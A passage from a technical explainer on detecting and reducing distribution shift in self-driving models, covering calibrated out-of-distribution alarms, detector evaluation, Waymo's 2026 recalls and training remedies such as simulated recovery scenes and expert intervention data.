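if there are no ties. The table shows invented results for two models. Rank 1 means the shortest distance or the fewest failures.

| Group | Rank by distance | Failures, model A (%) | Rank | Failures, model B (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks without cones | 1 | 3 | 1 | 60 | 5 |
| Rain | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| New city | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Motorway | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
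| Blocked road | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 4 |

For model A every D is 0, so ρ = 1. For model B the differences are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so Σ D² = 20 and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The two models differ only in the group of edited scenes. Without that group, ρ would be 1 for both, and the developer of model B would trust a distance that does not predict the worst failure. The test should therefore include edited scenes even though they are rare on real roads.

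With only five groups, a distance unrelated to failure would score 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, because one of the 120 possible orders gives ρ = 1 and four give 0.9. With ten groups, it would score about 0.56 or more equally often. The failure rates are uncertain too. With 100 scenes per group, the standard error of the difference between 5% and 8% is about 3.5 points, so those two groups could easily swap places in a repeat of the test. Resampling whole drives and recomputing ρ each time shows how much ρ varies.

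A high ρ for groups doesn't mean that distance predicts which single scenes fail. Suppose each group in the table has 100 scenes, the groups' distances do not overlap, and distance is unrelated to failure within a group. The AUROC for single scenes is then only 0.69 for model A, even though distance ranks its groups perfectly. For model B it is 0.32, which is worse than guessing. Reporting both ρ and AUROC shows whether distance predicts failure for single scenes as well as for groups.

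The difficulty of the scenes can distort this test too. If a second model has been trained on similar scenes, ranking the groups by the difference between the two models' failure rates removes much of this effect. A developer who tries several embeddings and distances should choose among them on one set of groups and report ρ on another, because the best of several will score well partly by luck.

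### Evidence for missing coverage and for shortcuts

If most failures come from gaps in the training data, errors should rise with a scene's overall distance from that data. If most come from shortcuts, errors should depend instead on whether the particular cue a model relies on still predicts the right action.

The correlation across 24 datasets fits the coverage account, but it could also arise because predictors rely on cues that don't hold outside their training data. A predictor trained on motorways, for example, might learn that traffic keeps going straight, which fails at roundabouts. Distant datasets tend to break more of these cues as well as contain more unfamiliar scenes.

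Leaving a whole area out of training is a more direct test of coverage. PlanT 2.0 lost more than half its driving score when one town was left out. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing town, although the smaller training set was also less varied. *LongComp* gives similar evidence, since a context missing from training did more harm there than a missing combination.

The edited roadworks are the strongest evidence for shortcuts, because the edit changes one cue and almost nothing else. PlanT 2.0's jump to normal speed after a turn of 10 to 15 degrees is similar evidence. Coverage alone doesn't explain why such a small change has such a large effect, or why one model fails when the cones are removed and another when the sign is removed. However, most of this evidence comes from CARLA, whose repetitive scenarios encourage shortcuts.

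The results on visited places support both accounts. Models do better on streets in the training data, as the coverage account predicts, but part of that benefit comes from memorizing the street, which is a shortcut.

A cleaner test of these explanations would edit the same scenes in two ways. One edit would remove a suspected cue, such as the cones. The other would change something irrelevant, such as the buildings behind the roadworks, by enough to move the embedding equally far. If distance itself drives the failures, both edits should cause similar numbers of them. If the model relies on the cones, only the first edit should make it crash, and no threshold on that distance could separate the two sets of scenes.

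## Setting alarms and operating limits

A scene's distance from the training data affects how a car drives only if a developer has decided which distances are too large and how the car should respond to them. To set the threshold, the developer needs to know how often familiar scenes produce large distances. Choosing the response means weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed danger.

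### Calibrating the threshold

The developer computes distances for familiar scenes that were not used to train the model or fit the distance measure. If false alarms on 5% of familiar scenes are acceptable, the threshold should be about the distance that 5% of these calibration scenes exceed.

Conformal calibration turns this into an exact rule. With n calibration scores and an accepted false-alarm rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold, where

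k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 950, so the car raises an alarm when a new score is above the 950th. The guarantee is that a new familiar query raises an alarm with a probability of at most 5%.

The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 950th calibration score only if it has one of the top 50 ranks, which happens 5% of the time. This rate holds even if the scores aren't Gaussian or the encoder is poor.

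That generality is also why the guarantee doesn't cover missed dangers. A detector that ignored the camera and drew a random number for each query would satisfy it but catch only 5% of dangerous scenes. Roadworks without cones may lie well inside the threshold, and more calibration on familiar scenes wouldn't reveal that.

A developer can instead calibrate the threshold on recorded failures. With 99 recorded failures and the threshold set at the fifth-lowest score, a new failure from the same source falls below the threshold, and so raises no alarm, at most 5% of the time. But the next serious failure may come from a scenario type that nobody has recorded, and the guarantee would not cover it. Calibrating on failures also does not limit the rate of false alarms.

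Even for familiar scenes, the guarantee applies only to the average false-alarm rate. Suppose 10% of familiar scenes are rainy. A detector could raise false alarms on 30% of rainy scenes and 2.2% of dry ones and still average about 5%. Separate thresholds for rain and dry weather would fix this, if the car can detect which applies. The rate also depends on which calibration scenes the developer collected. With 99 independent scenes, the actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 5%, and with 999 scenes about 0.7.

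Consecutive frames break the exchangeability assumption because they are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 100 drives are worth far fewer than 10,000 independent scenes. A simple remedy is to calibrate on only the highest score from each drive. With 199 drives and α = 1%, the threshold is the 198th smallest of these maxima, and at most 1% of new drives in familiar conditions will raise any alarm. The calibration drives should be about as long as those in service, and the model should be driving in both.

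One false alarm in 100 drives may still be too many for a large service. Waymo provides over half a million robotaxi trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At that volume, a false alarm on 1% of trips would mean about 5,000 false alarms a week.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 query in 1,000 is far from the training data, and that a detector catches 95% of far queries and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. This is an optimistic detector. At the same false-alarm rate, one of the best in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues caught only 65% of images with real rain. In 100,000 queries, the numbers would be:

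| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (about 1.9%) are right. At 10 queries a second, the car raises a false alarm every two seconds.

An alarm counts as "right" here if the query is far from the training data, even if the model doesn't fail on it. If the model fails on one in five far queries, and the detector flags those as often as it flags other far queries, only 19 of the 5,090 alarms coincide with a failure on a far query.

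For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, which still means one false alarm every 105 seconds. One false alarm an hour would require a rate of 1 in 36,000. To guarantee that rate, conformal calibration would need at least 35,999 nearly independent calibration scenes.

A high AUROC does not show that a detector works at such low rates, because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including many that are too high for use in a car. Suppose the scores of familiar and shifted scenes form two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.95. If the developer allows false alarms on 0.1% of familiar queries, the detector catches only about 22% of the shifted ones. A developer choosing a detector for a car therefore needs to know its detection rate at the false-alarm rate they intend to use.

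### Smoothing and delay

Queries far from the training data usually come in runs. A model queried 10 times a second may receive 50 of them in a row as the car approaches a flooded street, while a reflection may affect a single frame. A developer can therefore set the alarm to go off only when several consecutive scores exceed the threshold.

False alarms are seldom independent from frame to frame. If they were, requiring five high scores in a row would reduce them from one every two seconds to about one every 94 hours. But an odd-looking building that stays in view for three seconds produces about 30 high scores in a row, which is enough to trigger the alarm.

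The rule also delays every correct alarm. The fifth frame arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, and in that time a car travels 5.6 m at 50 km/h and 11.1 m at 100 km/h. If each far frame independently has a 95% chance of exceeding the threshold, the first five all exceed it only 77% of the time, and the delay is longer in the other 23% of cases.

A running average avoids a fixed delay. It updates a smoothed score m with each new score s:

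m<sub>t</sub> = βs<sub>t</sub> + (1 − β)m<sub>t−1</sub>

With β = 0.2, a threshold of 5 and scores that have been at 0, a jump to 30 that persists raises the average to 6 on the first frame and sets off the alarm. A sustained jump to 10 takes four frames to set it off, and a jump to 6 takes nine. The alarm is therefore slower to respond to milder anomalies, which can be just as dangerous as striking ones.

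Whichever rule the developer picks, calibration should use the smoothed scores. A threshold from single frames would no longer give the intended false-alarm rate.

### Choosing the response

In the example with 5,090 alarms, the car responds unnecessarily about 53 times for every far query it catches. If a response prevents all the harm a far query would otherwise cause, responding is worthwhile only when that harm is, on average, more than about 53 times the harm done by one unnecessary response. Lifting off the accelerator may meet that condition, but an emergency stop in fast traffic probably doesn't.

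In most situations, slowing down is useful and has little downside. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 12 m to stop from 50 km/h but 3 m from 25 km/h. A lower speed also gives the detector more frames before the car reaches the hazard.

Stopping prevents the car from driving into something ahead, but it blocks the road and can create a hazard behind. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* describes a Waymo car that blocked a lane in Austin in early May 2026, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through.

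*Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) proposes requiring the system to stop or give control to a human once the shift passes a threshold. But handing over control works only if someone is ready to take it. A driver who has been looking elsewhere needs time to understand the scene, and a robotaxi has no driver, so it has to wait for remote staff.

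Researchers tested a steering network in a simple game-engine simulator, adding or subtracting up to 120 from every pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. Steering was acceptable at +40, borderline at +80 and clearly wrong at +120. To measure the shift, they compared histograms of pixel values. One measure, histogram intersection, is 1 when two histograms are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

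Their results show how hard it is to set a threshold for such a measure. A brightness shift of 40 gave a histogram intersection of 0.63 for one pair of random frames but 0.37 for another. A threshold of 0.5 would have stopped the car only in the second case, even though the network could cope with that shift. Histograms also ignore where the pixels are, so a mirrored street has the same histogram as the original. The tests used recorded frames, so steering errors could not build up as they would on a real drive.

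A fallback planner is a simpler program that takes over when the alarm sounds, such as one that brakes for any solid object in its path. It helps only if it doesn't share the main model's weakness. In *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ drew no boxes around unfamiliar obstacles. A fallback planner that relied on the model's boxes would have crashed too, but one that used the raw LiDAR points might have stopped.

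Developers can also use two thresholds. The car slows down slightly when the score passes the lower one, which happens fairly often, and stops or calls remote staff when the score passes the much higher one. To avoid switching back and forth, the car should resume normal driving only when the score has fallen well below the threshold that triggered the response.

### Memory-bank detectors

A memory-bank detector in the car stores embeddings of training scenes and scores each new scene by the distance from its embedding to the nearest stored ones. This is the nearest-neighbour distance described earlier, adapted to the car's limited memory and computing time. Storing 500,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each takes about 1.5 GB at four bytes per number, and the car would have to search them several times a second.

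Keeping a random 1% of the embeddings would discard most of the rare scenes, so the car would raise alarms in situations that the training data covered. A better method starts with one embedding and repeatedly adds the training embedding that is farthest from those already in the bank. Once every training embedding lies within a distance r of the bank, the triangle inequality gives

d(z, training) ≤ d(z, bank) ≤ d(z, training) + r

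where each d is the distance from the query z to its nearest neighbour. Compression can therefore raise a score by at most r. The drawback is that the method also keeps freakish and mislabelled scenes, since those are far from everything else.

Some memory banks store small patches of images and score a new image by its most unusual patch. A single hay bale can raise an alarm even if the rest of the image is ordinary. However, this doesn't help when something is missing. An image of roadworks without cones contains only patches of road and an ordinary sign, which may all have close matches in the bank.

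A memory bank is also easy to update, which can be dangerous. If hay bales cause too many alarms, a developer can add a few pictures of them and the alarms will stop, but the driving model will be no better at avoiding hay bales. A scene belongs in the bank only after tests show that the model can handle it.

### Gradients as a warning

De Vita and colleagues built a detector that doesn't compare the query with stored embeddings. They took a trained trajectory predictor, left its encoder unchanged, and trained a new decoder to forecast the second half of the observed history from the first half. The second half has already happened, so the car can check this forecast at once. The score is the size of the gradient

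S = ‖∇<sub>h</sub> L<sub>past</sub>‖₂

where L<sub>past</sub> is the forecasting loss and h is the input to the decoder's last layer. The gradient measures how sharply the loss would change if h changed slightly.

When a forecast is confident but wrong, the gradient can increase far more than the loss. As a simplified example, suppose the decoder predicts one coordinate as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the forecast misses by 1 m. Leaving out a constant, the loss is 1/(2σ²) + ln σ, and the gradient with respect to μ has size 1/σ². With σ = 2 m, the loss is 0.82 and the gradient is 0.25. With σ = 0.5 m, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient is 4, so the loss is 60% higher but the gradient is 16 times as large.

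This may help explain the results on the Shifts dataset, where the loss had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, and the gradient reached 0.71. Gradients taken at other places in the network did worse, at 0.60 for the encoder's output and 0.59 for all parameters together.

The table gives the published AUROC for each test, together with the best comparison method. In the Argoverse tests, De Vita and colleagues removed one kind of movement from the training data and treated it as the shift. The last three tests used Highway, a simple traffic simulator.

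| Test | What the detector had to find | Gradient | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | New cities, rain, sleet and snow | 0.710 | 0.568 |
| Argoverse | Right turns | 0.713 | 0.610 |
| Argoverse | Left turns | 0.703 | 0.552 |
| Argoverse | High speeds | 0.792 | 0.708 |
| Highway, merging | Collision one second later | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Highway, intersection | Collision one second later | 0.961 | 0.679 |
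| Highway, roundabout | Collision one second later | 0.958 | 0.911 |

On Shifts and Argoverse, the detector is evaluated on how well it identifies novel scenes, so flagging a scene from a new city counts as correct even if the predictor forecasts that scene perfectly. An AUROC of 0.71 is also modest. If the detector's scores for shifted and unshifted scenes formed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 19% of the shifted scenes at a 5% false-alarm rate.

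On Argoverse, gradients were often smaller for the shifted scenes than for familiar ones, so an alarm for large gradients would miss many shifted scenes. A developer would need examples of the shift to learn whether it raises or lowers the score, but a detector of unknown scenes has to work without such examples. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training did not converge properly because they had removed so much data, including every trajectory faster than the median for the speed test. Results also varied more between runs on Argoverse than on the other two datasets.

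The Highway tests come closer to detecting failure. The detector was trained on 10,000 safe drives by a learned policy, then had to distinguish 1,000 new safe drives from 1,000 that ended in a collision. It took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute each score. But a second before a crash, the vehicles may already be moving in ways that don't occur in safe driving, so the score may reflect the start of the accident more than an unfamiliar situation.

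At 90 km/h, a warning one second before impact with a stationary obstacle leaves the car 25 m, but it needs about 39 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Braking alone could therefore reduce the impact but not prevent it.

### Disagreement between models

Several models trained on the same data from different random starting points tend to make similar predictions where the data determine the answer, and may make different ones elsewhere. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used these differences to detect unfamiliar scenes and to choose more cautious plans. Each of their models assigns a log-likelihood to a possible plan, which is high if the plan is typical of an expert according to that model.

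Here is an invented example with three models and two plans for a partly blocked road:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.67 | −6 | 5.56 |
| Slow down | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3.33 | −4 | 0.22 |

A planner that averages the models' values for each plan drives on. A planner that compares the lowest value for each plan slows down, because model 3 assigns a very low likelihood to an expert driving on. The high variance among the models' values for "drive on" can also trigger an alarm. Filos and colleagues proposed a version that requests guidance from a human expert when the models' uncertainty is too high.

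Disagreement between models comes closer to measuring failure than distance from the training data does. An unfamiliar building beside an open road increases an image distance, but the models may all still output the same action, driving straight ahead. However, models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut. If they have all learned to change lanes only for cones, they will all drive into roadworks that have no cones, and disagreement will stay low.

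Methods based on this work scored poorly in the Shifts comparison that De Vita and colleagues cite, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53. Using five models gave slightly lower scores than using one. These results don't settle whether disagreement can predict failure, because the test measured only how well the methods detected scenes from a new city or new weather. Models might agree in a new city because traffic there is easy to forecast.

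A developer can measure how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar scenes and how well it predicts failures by computing two AUROCs from the same scores. The first counts scenes of a type withheld from training as positives, and the second counts scenes where the model made a large error or crashed. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on withheld types and 0.55 on failures is useful for choosing which recordings to inspect, but its alarms are a poor reason to stop a car.

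### Operating limits

An alarm sounds when the car is already in an unfamiliar scene. Operating limits put the operational design domain into practice by restricting the roads, weather and times of day in which the service may drive. They are meant to keep the car out of unfamiliar scenes, so they must rely on information available in advance, such as a map, a speed limit or a weather forecast.

Distances from recorded drives can help to set operating limits. For example, if 1% of queries in light rain exceed the alarm threshold but 40% do in heavy rain, heavy rain is an obvious candidate for exclusion until closed-loop tests show how the model behaves in it. An operator can't exclude "scenes far from the training data" directly, because some of them, such as a lorry shedding its load, can't be predicted.

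Waymo had to tighten its operating limits several times in 2026. Its recalls involved software in cars it owns, so customers did not have to return anything. Waymo files these recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. FOX 7 Austin reported that the flood then swept the car away. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo defined the defect as a tendency on faster roads to "slow but not stop" for such water.

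An alarm that only detected the flood would have added little, because the system had already detected the water and responded too weakly. The filing doesn't establish why. The software may have underestimated the depth, or it may have estimated it correctly and given too much weight to keeping the vehicle moving.

On the day of the incident, Waymo set an interim operating limit, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the report on 6 May. The interim limit depends on the forecast and the map, so a car could still encounter a flooded road if a water main burst on a dry day.

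### Closed freeways

Waymo's next recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had not recognized the construction zone, or both. Measuring distance from the training data might help when a car fails to recognize a zone, if the encoder responds to cones and signs. It would not correct the priorities, because a car that recognizes the zone and enters it anyway needs a different decision rule.

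The dates of the 13 events also matter for setting alarms, because the cars all run much the same software and one road closure can cause several of them to fail on the same day. The events are therefore not independent samples, and a fleet needs a way to pass a warning from the first car to the rest. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its service recognized and responded to closures. It imposed new restrictions after the Bay Area events.

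New software then helped the cars recognize construction zones better, gave these zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available in these zones. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had narrowed its operating limits three days before those last incidents to reduce encounters with freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

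Such a limit can fail when it relies on knowing where the closures are, because road crews can move cones at short notice and police can close a freeway without cones. Rivers describes another incident, in which a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. A car can follow a ban on all freeways by using its map, without having to recognize traffic cones. But the ban also prevents every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have met no closure. At the end of November 2026, Waymo was still working on a remedy that would let its cars return to freeways.

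The 11 autumn incidents do not show whether the June software helped, because the published counts cover only incidents and not how many closures the cars passed before and after the update.

### Intersections under police direction

On 19 November, Waymo also filed a recall over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* connects it with a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

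AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source that paraphrases the filing, gives more detail. On 8 May, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page probably concerns the same event. It describes an 8 mph collision in Austin in May, with property damage and no reported injuries, after a Waymo car had stopped where police were directing traffic.

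If that account is right, a distance computed from single frames could have given the wrong signal. An officer standing in an intersection is unusual, so the distance would have been large while the car was waiting safely. Once the officer disappeared from view, the scene resembled any clear intersection, so the distance would have fallen just as moving became dangerous. Smoothing the distance over half a second would have delayed that fall only briefly. The car needed to remember the instruction until an officer changed it or it had good evidence that nobody was directing traffic any more.

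### What the recalls leave open about causes

The public record doesn't establish that distribution shift caused these recalls. Waymo left the cause field blank in both the flood filing and the June construction-zone filing, and didn't identify in either which parts of the system are learned. The public accounts of the November recalls don't attribute either problem to missing training data. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars handle normal conditions well and struggle when something unexpected happens, which may be true but is a journalist's interpretation.

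An earlier recall shows that a system can fail in a familiar situation after a change to its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November. School buses were as familiar after 20 August as before, so something in the new release probably caused the failure. The remedy may not have been enough either. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into cars that passed stopped school buses, and that most of these incidents happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

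To show that a training gap caused the flood incident, Waymo would have to search its training data for similar roads and measure how far the car's queries were from them. It would then have to replay the incident with two versions of the planner that differ only in whether their training included flooded roads. If both versions drove into the water, the cause would be something else, perhaps the depth estimate or a hand-written rule.

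## Reducing the gap

If a model fails on unfamiliar scenes because its training data lacked them, training it on more scenes like them should work. If it fails because it learned a shortcut, changing its inputs may work better, even without new data. Trying each remedy therefore also tests an explanation for the failures, provided that developers report what got worse as well as what improved.

### Simulated scenes off the recorded route

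Human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb or point the car the wrong way, so recordings contain few examples of how to recover. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) created such examples from about 100,000 recorded NAVSIM scenes. They rebuilt the streets with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as soft coloured blobs that can be rendered from new viewpoints. They then moved the car onto a different path for four seconds, after which it was up to 20 m ahead of or behind its recorded position, up to 2 m to the side and up to 20° off its recorded heading. Other vehicles reacted to the altered path.

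Each new position also needs a correct action for the model to imitate. Tian and colleagues compared two sources of these actions. A "recovery" expert searched human recordings for a path that led back to where the original driver had ended up. The other expert was a rule-based planner that was given the exact state of the scene and computed a new path. After filtering out paths that broke traffic rules or caused collisions, they had 147,000 scenes from the first expert and 237,000 from the second.

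The table gives each planner's EPDMS score without the simulated scenes and with the type of simulated training that worked best for it. The harder test has one stage with recorded scenes and one with rendered scenes, in which the car starts away from the recorded path.

| Planner | Ordinary test | Harder test, recorded stage | Harder test, rendered stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 81.5 → 84.4 | 61.3 → 66.3 | 39.2 → 44.8 |
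| DiffusionDrive | 84.2 → 85.9 | 66.7 → 67.5 | 40.5 → 46.8 |
| GTRS-Dense | 82.3 → 84.6 | 67.1 → 72.4 | 55.8 → 63.4 |

All three planners gained most in the rendered stage, as the coverage account predicts. But that stage renders its scenes with the same technique as the new training data, so part of the gain may come from the planners getting used to the technique's visual flaws. The ordinary test avoids this problem because it uses only real images, but most of its scenes are within a few metres of a training scene. The simulated data show those same training streets from new positions, which could help a planner memorize them. Repeating the experiment on the geographic split by Poh and colleagues would show how much of the gain remains on new streets.

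Another result fits the coverage account better. Tian and colleagues varied the number of real scenes from 10,000 to 100,000, with a fixed ratio of simulated to real scenes, and the benefit of simulation did not noticeably shrink as the number grew. It should have shrunk if simulated scenes merely made up for a shortage of recordings. More recordings of careful drivers apparently don't supply the missing off-route positions.

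The simulated data also lowered some scores. In the rendered stage, one comfort score fell from 70.6 to 42.9 for Latent TransFuser and from 72.8 to 31.9 for DiffusionDrive. Tian and colleagues attribute this drop to the rule-based expert. Both planners kept to their lanes better, but their scores for staying in the drivable area fell slightly, from 69.0 to 66.9 and from 72.8 to 72.1 respectively.

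Latent TransFuser also started to get worse once its training data had as many simulated scenes as real ones, while DiffusionDrive, a model of similar size, kept improving. Latent TransFuser outputs a single path. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left in one scene and on the right in a nearly identical one, a single-path model may learn the average, which leads into the obstacle. Extra coverage can add more of these contradictory examples. DiffusionDrive can represent both options because it starts from noisy versions of 20 typical paths and refines them.

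### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Tian and colleagues chose their altered paths without considering which mistakes a particular planner makes. This may matter because in *LaWanle*, a model trained on examples of artificial deviations learned to recover from them, but its own turns did not improve. *RoG-DAgger* instead collected examples while SimLingo drove in CARLA, much as Ross and colleagues did with their kart.

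SimLingo's original training data contained few moments just before a collision, yet the model encountered them often when it drove. Of 68 failures analysed on Bench2Drive, 53 involved a collision. The usual expert, PDM-Lite, was first tested on the two seconds before a collision. When its plans were run through a simple model of the car's motion, 29.6% still ended in a predicted collision, rising to 43.2% for plans from the final second. A model that imitated those plans would have learned to crash. PDM-Lite mostly responds to moving hazards by braking along a fixed path, which can be too late.

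The researchers therefore changed the expert in three ways:

- When braking alone would not prevent a collision, the expert also tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 0.2 m, up to 3 m.
- In one of the two data-collection runs, it takes control when braking would fail but another plan could still work, so SimLingo gets close to danger before the expert intervenes.
- It considers only road users within SimLingo's camera view, because SimLingo cannot learn to react to something it doesn't see.

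This produced about 51,000 samples, which the researchers mixed with the original training data. On *Fail2Drive*, the success rate rose from 55% to 66% on shifted routes and from 79.3% to 80.0% on ordinary routes, so the relative drop from ordinary to shifted routes shrank from 30.6% to 17.5%. The next table gives the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate on the shifted routes.

| Category | SimLingo | After further training | Change |
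|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 31.2 | 62.0 | +30.8 |
| Longitudinal control | 71.1 | 81.2 | +10.1 |
| Lateral control | 45.9 | 51.3 | +5.4 |
| Robustness | 86.8 | 80.7 | −6.1 |

The retrained model succeeded on 80% of fully blocked roads, although its new training data did not include that scenario. This suggests it learned to stop for obstacles more generally. However, it succeeded on only 20% of routes with a wall.

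The result for roadworks with missing parts looks more like a shortcut that remained after retraining. The model succeeded on all the ordinary versions but only 40% of the altered ones. Practice at avoiding collisions apparently did not teach it to recognize roadworks without the usual cues.

In the robustness category, the right response is to keep driving. The researchers suspect that the retrained model had become too cautious near oddly placed roadworks and ran out of time. That would be the opposite error to driving into a blocked road, and it is a reason to include harmless obstacles in any data meant to teach a model to stop.

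These results come from few routes. The published percentages are consistent with a single run of the 100 shifted routes, with 20 in the behaviour category and 25 in robustness. One robustness route changes the success rate by 4 points, so the loss of 6 points could easily be chance. The gain of 31 points is much less likely to be. The retrained version of SimLingo also uses a newer vision-language model than the original, which may explain part of the differences. On Bench2Drive, that change alone had little effect, with success rates of 66.4% for the newer version and 67.3% for the original.

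A simpler version of the method used PDM-Lite as the expert and stepped in only after an infraction or when the car was stuck. It achieved 66.7% on Bench2Drive, almost the same as before the extra training, while the full method achieved 73.5%. So the examples needed good timing and actions that worked, as well as coverage of the states that follow the model's own mistakes. PDM-Lite's examples produced the worse student even though it drives better than the other expert, with a success rate of 92.3% against 81.8%.

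### More scenes, or more varied scenes

In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of data volume. They generated 8,000 extra training scenarios across all CARLA towns and combined them with SimLingo's routes. They made five training sets with the same mix of scenarios, each about twice the size of the one before.

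A planner that outputs a single plan improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. A diffusion planner with otherwise the same design started slightly behind but kept improving at about the same rate up to the largest set. This agrees with *SIMSCALE*, which used real streets and different planners. With the extra routes, the diffusion version, BevAD, raised its Bench2Drive success rate from 55.3% to 72.7%. It also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which it had not done with less data.

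However, Bench2Drive uses scenario types that are in the training data. On *Fail2Drive*, BevAD's success rate still fell by 17.6% from ordinary to shifted routes. More examples of known scenario types can make a model much better without teaching it how to respond to unfamiliar obstacles, such as a wall.

Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, argues that variety matters more than volume. The study trained a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, on recorded positions and speeds of road users. The model doesn't predict the future positions themselves. It predicts an embedding of them, and its "surprise" is

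s = (1/d) ‖z<sub>pred</sub> − z<sub>target</sub>‖²

where z<sub>pred</sub> is the predicted embedding, z<sub>target</sub> is the embedding of what actually happened and d is the number of coordinates, here 512. All versions were tested on Argoverse 2 scenes held back from training.

| Training data | Scenes | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan only | 63,000 | 0.273 |
| Mixture of both | 63,000 | 0.228 |
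| Argoverse 2 only | 200,000 | 0.264 |
| All of both | 263,000 | 0.236 |

At equal size, the mixture reduced surprise by 16.5%. But it was drawn at random from a pool of 63,000 nuPlan scenes and 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes, so about 76% of it (48,000 scenes) came from Argoverse 2, the same dataset as the test. The model may have done better because its training data resembled the test data, rather than because the training data were more varied.

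The Argoverse 2 version is meant to rule this out, since it trained on even more scenes from the test dataset and still had higher surprise than the mixture. But its training became unstable, and Jaiswal ran it only once, without adjusting the learning rate. A stable version trained on 63,000 Argoverse 2 scenes would be a better control.

The measure itself is a bigger problem, because each model computes surprise in its own embedding space. If one model's embeddings, both predicted and actual, were half as large as another's, its surprise would be a quarter as high even if it predicted no better. A model that gave every scene the same embedding would have zero surprise. So lower surprise doesn't show that a model makes smaller driving errors, and Jaiswal acknowledges that the study did not test planning. Comparing position errors in metres on a third dataset would be a fairer test of whether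 variety helps.

### Changing the representation

The strongest evidence that a representation can encourage shortcuts comes from another experiment by Holtz and colleagues. Their model converts camera images into a grid of 100 × 100 cells, seen from above, and the planner can use any cell. The researchers hid the outer cells on the left and right, then merged each remaining block of 4 × 4 cells into one, leaving a grid of 25 × 15.

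With this coarser view, the Bench2Drive success rate rose from 36.4% to 57.4%, while the open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 m to 1.43 m. Masking the outer cells at test time, without retraining, raised success to 41.4%. Since the model was otherwise identical, information in those cells must have been making it drive worse. Before the change, the planner often gave weight to distant or hidden areas with no obvious bearing on its decision.

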